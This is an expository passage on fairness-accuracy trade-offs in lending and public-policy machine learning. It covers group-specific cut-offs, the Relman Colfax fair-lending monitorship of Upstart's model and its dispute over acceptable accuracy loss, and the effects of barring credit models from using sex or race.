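That saving depends on the baseline too. Hurlin and colleagues picked this tree because it was unfair. They also built another tree from the same inputs, with slightly different settings, which passed the test without repair. It had an AUC of 0.887, and even the best repaired tree cost 41% more. A lender would have done better to switch to that tree than to repair the unfair one. This is a clear case of model multiplicity, although the better tree came from tuning rather than from a search for fairness.

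The German results are weak evidence for two reasons. The researchers tested the trees on the same loans they had trained them on, which makes any model look better than it is. The data also included only 310 women, so a real difference in approval rates may not be statistically significant, and passing the test does not mean that the rates are equal. They repeated the exercise on 25,983 Taiwanese credit card clients, this time with separate test data. One repair lowered AUC from 0.770 to 0.767. Another, which was on the frontier for both AUC and cost, raised the cost by 3%.

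### When a constraint raises profit

A fairness constraint can also bring in more money for a reason that has nothing to do with a badly chosen algorithm. Elmachtoub, Kim and Tan (2026), in *Learning Fair Demand Models*, analyse a seller who charges two groups different prices. At price $p$, demand in group $g$ is $a_g + b_g p$, where $b_g$ is negative. The seller estimates $b_g$ from past sales, giving $\hat{b}_g$, and charges what looks like the most profitable price:

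$$p_g = -\frac{a_g}{2\hat{b}_g} + \frac{c}{2}$$

where $c$ is the cost of one unit. If the seller underestimates how sensitive a group is to price, it charges that group too much and loses sales. A fairness rule that caps the highest price then moves the price back towards the right level.

In one of their examples, $a_g$ is 1, the cost is zero and the true $b_g$ is −0.25, but the seller estimates it as −0.232. The most profitable price is 2, but the seller charges 2.16. Capping the price at 2 raises the seller's profit from this group by 0.6% and raises consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they do pay, by about 18%. The seller gains so little because profit changes little near the most profitable price. A cap below about 1.84 would leave the seller worse off than no cap.

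The result also depends on the direction of the mistake. If the seller had overestimated the group's sensitivity, the price it charges them would already be too low, and a binding cap would only reduce its profit further. The seller can't tell which case it is in, because if it could, it would correct the estimate. So fairness might turn out to be free or profitable, but this doesn't give a firm reason to expect it.

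Elmachtoub and colleagues also compare constraining prices with constraining the estimates used to set them. Constraining prices earns more when the estimates are accurate, but constraining the estimates can earn more when they are poor, because the constraint may happen to correct them.

One common rule requires the seller to predict demand equally well for both groups. In their model, the seller can comply by making its estimate worse for the group it understands better. The estimate can err in either direction, and one direction raises prices. If the software picks the direction at random, consumers lose on average from a mild version of the rule.

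### Public programmes with a fixed number of places

Outside lending, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) found that making models fairer caused almost no loss of accuracy. Their study, *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, used data from four programmes that can help only a limited number of people, buildings or projects.

| Programme | What the model predicts | Groups compared | Places |
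|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas | A jail booking within a year | White and non-white residents | 500 |
| Housing inspections in San Jose, California | A safety violation within a year | Buildings in richer and poorer areas | 500 |
| School support in El Salvador | Dropping out by next year | Students who are old for their grade, and others | 10,000 |
| DonorsChoose, a US crowdfunding site for teachers | A project missing its funding goal | Poorer and richer schools | 1,000 |

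The first three came from work with government agencies. For DonorsChoose, the researchers imagined a support programme and tested it on public data.

They measured accuracy by precision, the share of the chosen people who turn out to need the help. Their fairness rule was equal opportunity, which here means reaching the same share of the people in need in every group. To apply it, they ranked the people within each group and calculated, for each person, the share of the group's people in need that the programme would reach by going that far down the list. They then merged the lists in order of that share and stopped when the places ran out, which gave each group its own cut-off. They set the cut-offs on one period's data and tested them on a later period, as a real programme would have to.

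Without the rule, white residents in need in Kansas were about 50% more likely to get a place than non-white residents, and the disparity in El Salvador was as large as 250%. The rule greatly reduced these gaps, and the models' precision changed by less than one percentage point in all four programmes, which in Kansas means fewer than five people out of 500.

None of the changes in precision was statistically significant. The study had five to ten test periods for each programme, so it could easily have missed a small loss, but a large one is unlikely. The rule still left some people worse off, because the number of places was fixed and each additional place for one group came from someone in the other, who may have needed it just as much.

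More elaborate methods did not help. Rodolfa and colleagues tried choosing the best model for each group separately. This was no more accurate, and it worked less well for Hispanic residents, who made up only 11% of the people in the Kansas data. A method that builds the fairness rule into training also failed on the Kansas data. It equalises error rates at the model's own cut-off, but the programme needed exactly 500 people, and the method's top 500 were no more equal than an unconstrained model's.

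### Large losses and small ones on the same data

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (September 2026) found much larger losses with a similar approach. Narla applied group-specific cut-offs in eight evaluations based on seven data sources. Accuracy losses ranged from about zero to 15.9 percentage points.

Equalising the predicted pass rates of racial groups, in data on whether US law students passed the bar exam, reduced performance by very different amounts depending on the model. The loss was 15.9 points with gradient boosting, 14.8 with logistic regression and 1.0 with a random forest. All three models narrowed the gap in predicted pass rates by 96% or 97%.

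The 15.9-point loss partly reflects a change in how the cut-offs were chosen. The unconstrained models used a standard cut-off, whereas the software chose the constrained models' cut-offs to maximise balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on people who passed and the accuracy on people who failed. If few people fail, maximising balanced accuracy leads a model to predict many more failures, with or without a fairness rule. Narla acknowledges that the losses include the effect of this change, but did not separate it from the effect of the fairness rule by running an unconstrained model that also maximised balanced accuracy.

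In data from Lending Club, a US online lender, gradient boosting flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as the richest quarter. With the fairness constraint, the two rates were almost equal, but the share of borrowers flagged rose from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, although only 20% defaulted. A lender that refused everyone flagged would have achieved equality by turning away many more borrowers, both poor and rich. The study does not report the accuracy loss for its two lending data sets, so the range of losses it gives is not direct evidence about credit.

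The change of goal may also explain why the random forest lost so little. In two other data sets, Narla found that random forests fitted their training records almost perfectly. If a model makes hardly any mistakes on the records used to choose its cut-offs, a new goal should change those cut-offs very little. Narla did not test this explanation on the law school data.

A fairness constraint can make a nearly fair model less fair. In three of the four cases where the initial gap in predicted rates was below 0.05, the constraint widened it. For loans to US farm businesses, the gap between types of business grew from 0.009 to 0.031 with gradient boosting. When the initial gap was above 0.2, the constraint narrowed it in 9 of 14 cases, and in 13 of 14 after Narla excluded groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data, including one with a single member.

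### Why the losses differ so much

The studies disagree partly because they use different baselines. Rodolfa and colleagues compared each model with itself before and after applying the fairness rule, and kept its goal and the number of places the same. Their small losses are therefore easier to interpret than the figures from Kozodoi and colleagues or from Narla. Rodolfa and colleagues also used equal opportunity, which causes smaller losses than equal error rates.

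The same change can also reduce profit by a much larger percentage than precision. If a fairness rule replaces 60 of the 500 people on a list with people who are 5 percentage points less likely to be the right choice, the list contains three more mistakes and precision falls by 0.6 points. If the 500 people are borrowers, and a repaid loan earns 200 dollars while a default loses 800, replacing three repaid loans with three defaults costs the lender 3,000 dollars. That is 4% of the lender's profit if 95% of the original borrowers would have repaid, and 12% if 85% would have.

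The most important factor in either case is how much the newcomers differ from the people they replace. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the difference was small in their programmes because need far exceeded the number of places. In El Salvador, about a quarter of some 300,000 students dropped out each year, and there were 10,000 places, so students just below the cut-off were probably almost as likely to drop out as those just above it. The researchers did not test this explanation directly, and in Kansas they found no loss of precision at any list size they tried.

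The loan data fit the same explanation, however. Reject option classification narrowed the gap on all seven data sets, but its cost varied enormously:

| Data set | Borrowers who defaulted | Error-rate gap, before and after | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK lender | 4% | 0.21 to 0.02 | +1% |
| GMSC | 7% | 0.14 to 0.05 | −4% |
| Home Credit | 8% | 0.24 to 0.02 | −5% |
| Taiwan | 23% | 0.09 to 0.03 | −20% |
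| PAKDD (data competition) | 26% | 0.41 to 0.06 | −42% |
| Germany | 30% | 0.20 to 0.09 | −48% |
| Benelux lender | 33% | 0.27 to 0.07 | −24% |

In the first three data sets, the models refused about 44% of applicants even though at least 92% of all borrowers repaid. Most of the people refused were therefore good borrowers, and the lender could approve some of them in place of others at little cost. In the other four, many more of the refused applicants would have defaulted. Seven data sets are too few to be conclusive, and these percentages have all the weaknesses of the study's profit formula. Still, the cost is much more closely related to the share of good borrowers among refused applicants than to the initial gap or how much it narrowed.

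Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses when a programme has enough places to reach people at low risk, or when a model predicts much less accurately for one group than for another. The first condition applies to a lender that already approves most good applicants, because the people it still refuses are mostly bad risks.

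## Upstart and the fairer model it declined

Upstart is a US company whose machine-learning model prices and approves personal loans for banks and investors. From December 2020 to March 2024, it let a law firm test the model for discrimination, search for a fairer version and publish many of the results. This produced one of the few public records of how a working lender responds when someone finds it a fairer model, something studies of public loan data can't show.

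In February 2020, an advocacy group called the Student Borrower Protection Center had reported that Upstart charged people more for having attended colleges that serve minority students. Upstart disputed this. But it stopped grouping colleges by their students' admission test scores, grouped them by graduates' incomes instead, and adjusted those incomes so that colleges with mostly minority students counted the same on average as the rest. The center, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and Upstart then appointed Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, as an independent monitor. Upstart paid for the work, according to American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?*

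Upstart's model predicts how likely each applicant is to default and how likely they are to repay early, which costs the lender interest. Upstart uses these predictions to calculate an interest rate that should give investors the return they want. It refuses the applicant if that rate is above every eligible lender's maximum. A change in predicted risk can therefore change both the interest rate an applicant is offered and whether they get a loan.

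### The three-step test

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021) sets out the three questions that determine whether a model has an unlawful disparate impact:

1. Does the model put a protected group at a material disadvantage?
2. If so, does it serve a legitimate business need?
3. If it does, could an alternative serve that need with less disadvantage to the group?

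In court, the people suing must prove that the disadvantage and an alternative exist, and the lender must prove the business need. The Federal Trade Commission and other federal agencies have since stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

The monitor measured disadvantage with the adverse impact ratio. A ratio below 0.90 triggered a search for alternatives if the gap was also statistically significant. Upstart doesn't ask applicants for their race, so the monitor used estimates based on surnames and home areas. In early 2021, Black applicants were the only group with an approval ratio below 0.90 compared with non-Hispanic white applicants, and their ratio was still below 0.90 a year later. Differences in interest rates stayed within the monitor's limits for every group.

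The monitor did not adjust these ratios for creditworthiness. A standard credit input can cause a gap, but the lender may be able to replace it with another input that predicts just as well. Adjusting for the original input at the start would hide that possibility. Because a standard input can cause the gap, a low ratio does not prove that a lender broke the law, and Relman Colfax treated it only as a reason to look for an alternative.

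The threshold also affects which alternatives a lender can use. In one of the monitor's hypothetical examples, a new model raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. A rule against making any group worse off would exclude this model, but a threshold of 0.90 would allow it because the ratio for women stays above 0.90.

On the second question, the monitor assumed that Upstart had a legitimate need to predict default and early repayment accurately. Most of the monitor's work, and all of the later dispute, concerned the third question.

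### How the monitor searched

The monitor's technical consultants built a copy of Upstart's model and trained it on many combinations of its inputs. For each combination, they adjusted the settings that a developer fixes before training, then measured the model's error and its gaps between groups. Some alternatives kept all the inputs and changed only the settings. The plan was to retrain promising candidates in Upstart's own system to check that the results did not depend on the copy.

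The consultants used applicants' estimated race to choose between models, but it was not an input to the models, so any two applicants with the same inputs would get the same decision. This avoids the legal problem with group-specific cut-offs.

An alternative model qualified only if it did not create a new gap for another protected group, worsen an existing one or predict much less accurately for some groups. It also could not perform "meaningfully worse" than the baseline, Upstart's existing model. The monitor judged performance by the measure Upstart used, a confidential score that combines errors in predicting default with errors in predicting early repayment. Lower scores are better.

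The search had two important limits. Its goal was to narrow gaps in predicted default but not in early repayment. Like most studies of lending, it also used only loans that the lender had approved.

### Model 2 and Model 4

Most of the alternative models were either too inaccurate or no fairer than the baseline. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) compares two of the better ones with it.

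| Change from the baseline | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, and at least 0.90 |
| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Partners' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Partners' annual rate of return | −0.45 percentage points | −1.27 percentage points |

The partners are the banks and investors that fund the loans. Both models would also have lowered the average interest rate for Black borrowers.

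The public report leaves out the approval ratios and the baseline's error score as commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't tell how large 4.8 points is relative to the total error, or how many more Black applicants would have got loans. The changes in profit are easier to interpret.

If the figures for loans and profit refer to the same applicants, partners would fund 3.7% more loans with Model 2 and earn 3.6% less in total, or about 7% less per loan. With Model 4, they would earn about 21% less per loan. Each 1% increase in loans reduces profit by about 1% up to Model 2 and by about 1.3% between Model 2 and Model 4, so the extra loans become more expensive, as in the earlier example with three score bands.

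### Who would have gained and who would have lost

Upstart collects a fee from its partners whenever an applicant accepts a loan, so either alternative would have directly increased its revenue. The partners would have borne the direct loss, whereas a lender is usually assumed to pay for the fairness of its own model.

But Upstart depends on its partners' money. If loans kept performing worse than expected, banks and investors would probably take their capital elsewhere, and Relman Colfax counted this as an indirect cost to Upstart. The monitor didn't estimate how large a loss the partners would tolerate. It also left out possible benefits of a fairer model, such as a better reputation or less legal risk.

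Who bears the losses may soon change. In July 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which licenses national banks, gave preliminary approval for an Upstart bank in *Corporate Decision #1382* (2026). Upstart plans to move its lending operations there. According to *Who loses when Upstart becomes its own lender?* (Pape, 2026), the new bank will replace the partner banks as the main originator, but investors will keep buying loans. Upstart would then bear the loss from a less accurate model on any loans it kept, while investors would still bear it on the rest.

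The main danger for borrowers is that a more generous model approves people who then default. The monitor checked this on loans from 2013 to 2021, using a score that combines the share of defaulters a model identifies with the share of its default predictions that are correct. Model 2 did as well as the baseline. Model 4 missed more defaulters but also flagged fewer people who would repay.

Model 2's higher error may therefore come mainly from worse predictions of early repayment. If so, partners would lose some interest income, but borrowers would be no more likely to get loans they couldn't repay. However, the check was coarse because it tested only whether the models sorted borrowers correctly into likely defaulters and others, while Upstart's interest rates depend on the exact probabilities.

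### Profit estimates that assume the old model is right

To estimate the partners' profit, the monitor, Relman Colfax, had to assume how borrowers would behave under each model. It assumed that the baseline's predictions were exactly right, but acknowledged that this was false and called it a serious limitation.

For example, an investor might want an average return of 5% on a one-year loan to someone who will repay nothing if they default. The baseline puts the chance of default at 10%, so Upstart has to charge 16.7% interest. An alternative model puts it at 7%, so 12.9% is enough. At the lower rate, the investor earns only 1.6% if the baseline is right, but the full 5% if the alternative is right. The monitor's method would give a return of 1.6% in both cases. Even a model that predicted better than the baseline would therefore appear to reduce the investor's return wherever it led to a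 lower rate.

Two other facts suggest the estimates were too pessimistic. All three models predicted more defaults than occurred among borrowers from 2017 and early 2018, and Model 4 overpredicted the least. The estimates also left out income from creditworthy applicants whom Upstart's model had refused.

Still, the true cost was probably not zero, because both alternatives had worse error scores than the baseline, and those scores compare predictions with what borrowers actually did. The 3.6% figure is a rough estimate, more likely to be too high than too low. It also can't be matched exactly to the gain in fairness, because the monitor calculated the approval ratios with one pricing strategy and profit with another, which Upstart considered more realistic.

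### Two ways to decide whether a model is worse

Upstart estimates a model's error by cross-validation. It divides past loans into, for example, five parts, trains the model on four and measures the error on the fifth. It repeats this until it has tested the model on every part, then averages the errors. The errors vary from part to part, so the average is uncertain. The monitor calculated a standard error of 10 points for the baseline. On a new set of similar loans, the average would have a 68% chance of falling within 10 points of the original and a 95% chance of falling within 20.

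The monitor proposed accepting any fairer model whose average error was within 10 points of the baseline's. It reasoned that Upstart uses its own model knowing that the error could turn out 10 points higher, so Upstart must consider that level of performance good enough. Model 2 met this standard and Model 4 did not.

To compare two models, Upstart trains both on the same parts of the data, subtracts one model's error from the other's on each part, and tests whether the average difference is distinguishable from zero. It uses at least 15 pairs of errors.

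Write $b_i$ for the baseline's error on part $i$, $m_i$ for the alternative's error, and $d_i = m_i - b_i$ for the difference. With $k$ parts, the monitor accepts the alternative if

$$\bar{d} \le \frac{s_b}{\sqrt{k}}$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average difference and $s_b$ is the standard deviation of the baseline's errors. Upstart's approach instead uses the standard deviation of the differences, $s_d$, and treats the alternative as worse if

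$$\frac{\bar{d}}{s_d/\sqrt{k}}$$

is large, with a typical cut-off of about 2.

These tests can give opposite answers on the same data. Here is an invented example with five parts:

| Part | Baseline error | Alternative error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 970 | 973 | 3 |
| 2 | 990 | 995 | 5 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,004 | 4 |
| 4 | 1,010 | 1,016 | 6 |
| 5 | 1,030 | 1,036 | 6 |
| Average | 1,000 | 1,004.8 | 4.8 |
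| Standard error of the average | 10.0 | 10.5 | 0.6 |

The alternative's average error is 4.8 points higher, well within the monitor's limit of 10. But 4.8 is about eight times the standard error of the difference, so by Upstart's method the alternative is clearly worse. Some parts of the data are harder for both models to predict. Subtracting one model's errors from the other's removes this shared variation and leaves a small but very consistent gap.

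Upstart's method is the better way to find out which model is more accurate. If the next group of borrowers is hard to predict, a partner using the alternative will suffer from both that and the extra 4.8 points. Upstart's willingness to accept unavoidable bad luck doesn't show that it should accept a less accurate model, which it can avoid.

The monitor objected that a statistically significant difference may be too small to matter. With enough loans, a lender could detect a loss of a tenth of a point and reject a much fairer model because of it. Upstart usually doesn't update its own model for a gain of less than one point, because the gain wouldn't justify the cost of the update.

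But the monitor's range doesn't measure what matters to the business either, because it depends on how much data the lender tests on. With 15 test results instead of five, the range would shrink from about 10 points to about 5, and Model 2 would only just fall within it. A lender that measured its model's performance more precisely would have to give up less performance for fairness, even if the loss cost it the same amount of money.

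A fixed limit on lost performance would avoid both problems. Relman Colfax reported that some lenders already have one, such as a maximum fall of 5% in the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. They sometimes choose the same limit they use to decide when an ageing model needs rebuilding. Upstart replied that its position differs from a traditional bank's because its business is to provide the most accurate predictions possible to investors who care a great deal about accuracy.

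The law didn't settle the matter, and the monitor knew of no ruling on models like these. Under the official commentary on the federal lending regulation, the test was whether the lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by means with a less disparate impact. Some courts have required the alternative to be "equally effective", while others have required only that it serve the lender's needs. The monitor thought a court might well accept its standard, but conceded that a court could adopt a stricter one and that the estimated loss of partners' profit might count against the alternatives.

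### A gap that almost disappeared

The monitor also tested whether a difference measured during development would persist on later loans. The consultants trained a new baseline and a fairer alternative on about four years of loans from before December 2018. They built this pair for the experiment, and both models were simpler than Upstart's full model and Model 2.

On other loans from 2014 to 2018, the alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the baseline's. On loans from the first quarter of 2019, it was only 0.4 points higher, and the alternative did better in two of the five parts the consultants had divided those loans into. The baseline's advantage may have depended partly on conditions specific to the earlier period.

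This is the monitor's best evidence that small differences in error don't matter much in practice, but Relman Colfax listed several reasons for caution. The consultants had used loans up to early 2021 to decide which inputs the alternative should drop, so information from the test period influenced its design. The monitor couldn't tell whether this helped the alternative. The same problem affected the comparison on the earlier loans, so it doesn't obviously explain why the gap shrank. The test also covered only loans that Upstart had approved.

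One quarter is also a short test period. Borrowers in early 2019 may have been unusual in a way that favoured the alternative, and the baseline could have regained its lead later. Repeating the experiment over many quarters would show whether gaps of this size usually fade. Upstart's partners would have learned more about their likely losses from those results than from either side's statistical test.

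### What Upstart accepted and what it declined

Upstart never had a practical chance to adopt Model 2. It had updated its own model before the monitor finished the analysis, so Model 2 was an alternative to a model it no longer used. Relman Colfax wrote that it would probably have recommended Model 2 otherwise. Instead, it asked Upstart to run the same kind of search on its current model and every future update, and to adopt fairer models that fell within the range of uncertainty.

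Upstart agreed to most of this. According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), the company adopted the 0.90 threshold, improved its search for alternatives and accepted the conditions that protect other groups. It declined only the standard for deciding when a fairer model performs well enough. The final report makes clear that the dispute was about this standard, although the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024) describes it as a dispute about an alternative model the monitor proposed.

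The monitor considered the disagreement critical. Despite model multiplicity, a fairer model will often score slightly worse on the measure developers optimised the baseline for. A lender that requires equal performance would therefore "rarely if ever" adopt a fairer model, even when the difference had little effect on its business. The monitor warned that elaborate testing could then become "window-dressing".

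Upstart said its stricter standard could still lead to substantial improvements. It may be right, but the monitor did not verify this. The monitor also did not publish a comparison between Upstart's later models and fairer alternatives, so it isn't known how many applicants lost out because Upstart rejected the less strict standard.

Upstart also proposed a special purpose credit program, which US law permits for groups that would otherwise struggle to get credit. The program would have offered lower rates to disadvantaged applicants, identified by their neighbourhood, and each lending partner could have chosen whether to take part. The monitor and the two advocacy groups decided they were not in a position to endorse it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has since withdrawn its guidance on such programs, according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*.

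### Upstart's approach since then

Upstart now searches for alternatives with adversarial debiasing, one of the training methods that Kozodoi and colleagues tested. In *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing*, Upstart reports that removing inputs had reduced accuracy without improving fairness much, while adjusting the settings had helped only slightly and was slow and expensive. The monitor had combined these two techniques to find Model 2.

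Upstart first trains its main model for accuracy alone and leaves it unchanged. A separate model then adjusts the predictions to make group membership harder to detect, while keeping them as close to the originals as it can. This lets Upstart see exactly how the adjustment changed each prediction. The company describes the loss of accuracy as minimal but gives no figures, so the results cannot be compared with Model 2's.

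At the end of the monitorship, Upstart planned to use the new method only when a group's approval ratio was below 0.80 or when the model overpredicted defaults for a protected group. For other ratios between 0.80 and 0.90, it would keep using a more traditional search, citing operating costs. Relman Colfax recommended using the better method in all these cases.

In *The State of Fair-Lending Testing*, Upstart asked regulators to set a common threshold for approval ratios, suggesting 0.80 as an example, and to define an acceptable loss of accuracy. Upstart therefore accepts in principle that a lender might have to give up some accuracy for fairness, but it objected to how the monitor decided how much.

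Upstart's own fairness figures use a different baseline. According to its *2025 Access to Credit Report*, its model would approve 52% more Black applicants than a traditional model with seven inputs, and 41% more applicants overall. The approval rate for Black applicants relative to the overall rate would therefore be about 8% higher than under the traditional model. This is good evidence that a more accurate model can also be fairer than a simple one. But the figures don't show how large the remaining gap is, or whether Upstart could narrow it further with little loss of accuracy, which was the question in the monitorship.

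### Is Upstart a typical case?

Relman Colfax wrote that when it tests credit models, it often finds a significant disparity for at least one protected group, as it did with Upstart's. It also said that fairer alternatives commonly perform somewhat worse on the lender's chosen measure, as Model 2 did.

Upstart refused to accept a measurable loss, but some lenders accept a small one, as the interviews by Black and colleagues showed. A lender that keeps its loans can decide for itself whether a small loss is worthwhile, while Upstart also has to persuade the people who fund its loans. Kareem Saleh, whose company FairPlay AI sells fairness testing, told American Banker that disagreement over how to weigh fairness against accuracy was keeping fairer models out of use more generally.

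Model 2's cost may be due more to the search method than to fairness. A better search might have found an equally fair model that cost the partners less. FinRegLab (2023), a research organisation that has tested automated debiasing on credit models, concluded that such tools can give lenders "a more robust toolkit for mitigating disparate impacts". This agrees with Upstart's experience that removing inputs works poorly. However, adversarial debiasing hardly narrowed the gap between groups in tests by Kozodoi and colleagues, and Hays and colleagues found that retraining alone soon stopped producing gains.

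Model 2 also may not have been fairer in every respect. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2025), in *Differential Validity in Fair Lending*, argue that US fair lending practice focuses too narrowly on gaps in approvals and interest rates, and neglects whether a model predicts equally well for each group. The monitor had made equal predictive performance across groups one of its conditions for recommending a model. But after Upstart updated its own model, the monitor never checked whether Model 2 would have met that condition.

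## Loan models barred from using sex or race

When Relman Colfax searched for fairer versions of Upstart's model, it considered only models that did not use applicants' race or sex. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has imposed this restriction on US lenders since the 1970s. It covered only sex and marital status at first, and Congress added race, age and other characteristics in 1976. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) explain in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* that loan officers made most decisions at their own discretion at the time. The ban took away an officer's most obvious way to discriminate, but it also takes information away from statistical models, which can then make systematic mistakes about whole groups.

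Age is a partial exception. Lenders may use it in a statistically sound model, as long as being elderly does not count against an applicant (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2024, *Modernizing Fair Lending*).

### How hiding sex can hurt women

Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply for a loan and the lender knows only how long each has worked. Women tend to have shorter work histories, but they repay more often than men with the same history. As before, a repaid loan earns the lender 200 dollars and a default costs it 800, so the lender breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment.

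| Work history | Men | Share who repay | Women | Share who repay | Share of everyone who repays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 500 | 92% | 100 | 96% | 93% |
| Short | 300 | 74% | 100 | 86% | 77% |

If the lender can use applicants' sex, it approves everyone with a long history and women with a short one, and earns 82,000 dollars. If it can't, it has to treat everyone with a short history alike. Only 77% of them repay, so it refuses them all and earns 76,000 dollars, or 7.3% less. Men's approval rate stays at 62.5%, but women's falls from 100% to 50%, and 86 of the 100 women it refuses would have repaid.

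Women lose here because most people with short histories are men. If 300 women and 100 men had short histories, 83% of the group would repay and the lender would approve them all. Under the ban, 100 men would then get loans that the lender would otherwise have refused them.

### Three legal regimes and the same borrowers

In *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for this effect in public data on more than 300,000 borrowers from Home Credit, whose loans Kozodoi and colleagues also studied. Kelley and colleagues trained models under three sets of rules, which Ovchinnikov (2022) describes in *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending*.

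| May the lender collect data on sex? | May its model use sex to decide on loans? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Singapore |
| Yes | No | European Union |
| No | No | United States, except for mortgages |

INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias* reports that US rules barring loan models from using sex increased discrimination nearly 2.8 times and lowered profit by about 0.25%, compared with allowing models to use it. In a simulation described in Smith School of Business' *AI Bias*, letting the model use sex cut women's rejection rate by 30% to 50% and left men's unchanged. For example, a lender that rejected 20% of women would instead reject 10% to 14%.

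The measure of discrimination compares the share of approved women who repay with the share of approved men who do. If approved women repay more often, the lender may be holding women to a higher standard. In the example above, this gap is one percentage point when the lender can use sex and four points when it can't, so it grows fourfold. But a ratio like 2.8 doesn't show whether the gap is large or small. The gap can also exist when everyone faces the same cut-off, if more women than men are very safe borrowers.

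The lender's loss is much smaller than in the example, probably because most of the women it wrongly refused were close to the break-even point.

Leaving out sex also harmed the models indirectly, by changing which other inputs they used. Machine-learning developers usually have software choose which inputs to keep and how to combine them. Some inputs predict repayment well only in combination with sex, so the software drops them when sex is missing. Even so, machine-learning models were less discriminatory and more profitable than logistic regression under all three sets of rules.

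A lender that is allowed to collect data on sex but not use it in decisions can rebalance the training data, for instance by counting each woman several times. In the example, counting each woman four times would raise the apparent repayment rate for short work histories from 77% to 81%. The lender would then approve all 400 of those applicants, including the 300 men, and its profit would fall from $76,000 to $64,000. Kelley and colleagues found that rebalancing reduced discrimination, with varying effects on accuracy and profit.

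They also tried guessing each applicant's sex from other data. A lender that works in several countries could train a model to do this in countries where it may collect data on sex, then use the model in the others. The guesses were up to 91% accurate. Using them reduced discrimination by almost 70% and raised profit by 0.15%, more than half of what the ban had cost. Kelley and colleagues describe their remedies as legally permissible, but this one looks risky in the United States, where lenders also exclude close proxies for protected characteristics. The accuracy of the guesses also shows that permitted inputs carry much of the forbidden information, which *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) calls redundant encoding.

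*FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History* (Chioda, Gertler and colleagues, 2024) reports similar evidence from a working lender in Mexico. It found that using separate models for men and women could make lending fairer with no substantive effect on predictive performance.

### An audit of a US online lender

Coots and colleagues examined 79,251 three-year personal loans that a large US online platform made in 2019. Software alone had set the terms, and the researchers could see all the inputs to the platform's risk model. The platform had estimated borrowers' race from their names and addresses, and their sex from their first names.

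The audit compares how profitable the loans were. If a lender judges risk correctly and charges accordingly, loans to different groups should earn about the same return. A group whose loans earn more has probably paid too much for its level of risk.

| Borrowers | Default rate | Average interest rate | Lender's annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10.5% | 19.6% | 9.1% |
| Men | 11.8% | 19.7% | 8.3% |
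| Black | 13.4% | 20.2% | 7.7% |
| Hispanic | 12.4% | 20.3% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| White | 10.7% | 19.4% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Asian | 10.6% | 19.1% | 8.3% to 8.8% |

Men defaulted more often than women but paid almost the same interest rate. Black borrowers defaulted more often than Hispanic borrowers and paid a slightly lower rate. By this test, the platform's prices favoured men and Black borrowers.

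The platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, and men and Black borrowers were among the riskier groups, so a deliberate choice to accept lower returns on safer loans can't explain these gaps. The gaps also remained when the researchers estimated what the platform would have earned if every approved applicant had taken the first offer, so they don't seem to come from some groups shopping around more.

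The most likely cause is error in the risk estimates. The platform withheld its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained a substitute model on the same inputs. The substitute underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated how often women would. The platform's interest rates fit this pattern. Among borrowers charged the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men.

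Adding race and sex to the substitute model corrected these errors. The ranking of applicants barely improved, with AUC rising from 0.665 to 0.667, but the estimated risk of whole groups changed, which affects who gets a loan and at what interest rate. Approval rates would rise by about 1.5 percentage points for women and fall by 0.5 points for men and 3 points for Black applicants. Average interest rates would stay about the same for women and rise by 0.3 points for men and 0.8 points for Black borrowers. An extra 0.8 points adds about $130 in total to a three-year loan of $8,700 at 20%.

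US law forbids this correction. A lender could instead look for permitted inputs that explain the remaining differences, but nobody knows which inputs would do so or whether lenders could collect them.

The audit is stronger evidence about prices than about approvals. If a lender arbitrarily refused half of its creditworthy Black applicants and charged the rest rates that matched their risk, its returns would still look fair. The audit also covers only one lender and relies on estimates of race, which may understate the gaps. However, Coots and colleagues cite other studies in which consumer credit scores underestimated risk for Black borrowers and overestimated it for women.

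### Scores that are noisier for some groups

Knowing an applicant's race or sex helps when a score is wrong on average for a group. It helps less when the score is noisy, meaning too high for some members of the group and too low for others. Caro and colleagues point out, as Hardt and colleagues did, that approval rates can be equal even when one group's scores are noisy. A lender could equalize the rates by using an accurate score for one group and approving applicants from the other at random.

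Caro and colleagues therefore want regulators to weigh accuracy for each group alongside approval rates. Their main measure is the approval rate among people who would repay, which the equal opportunity criterion requires to be the same for each group. In support, they cite the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which aims to make credit "equally available to all credit-worthy customers".

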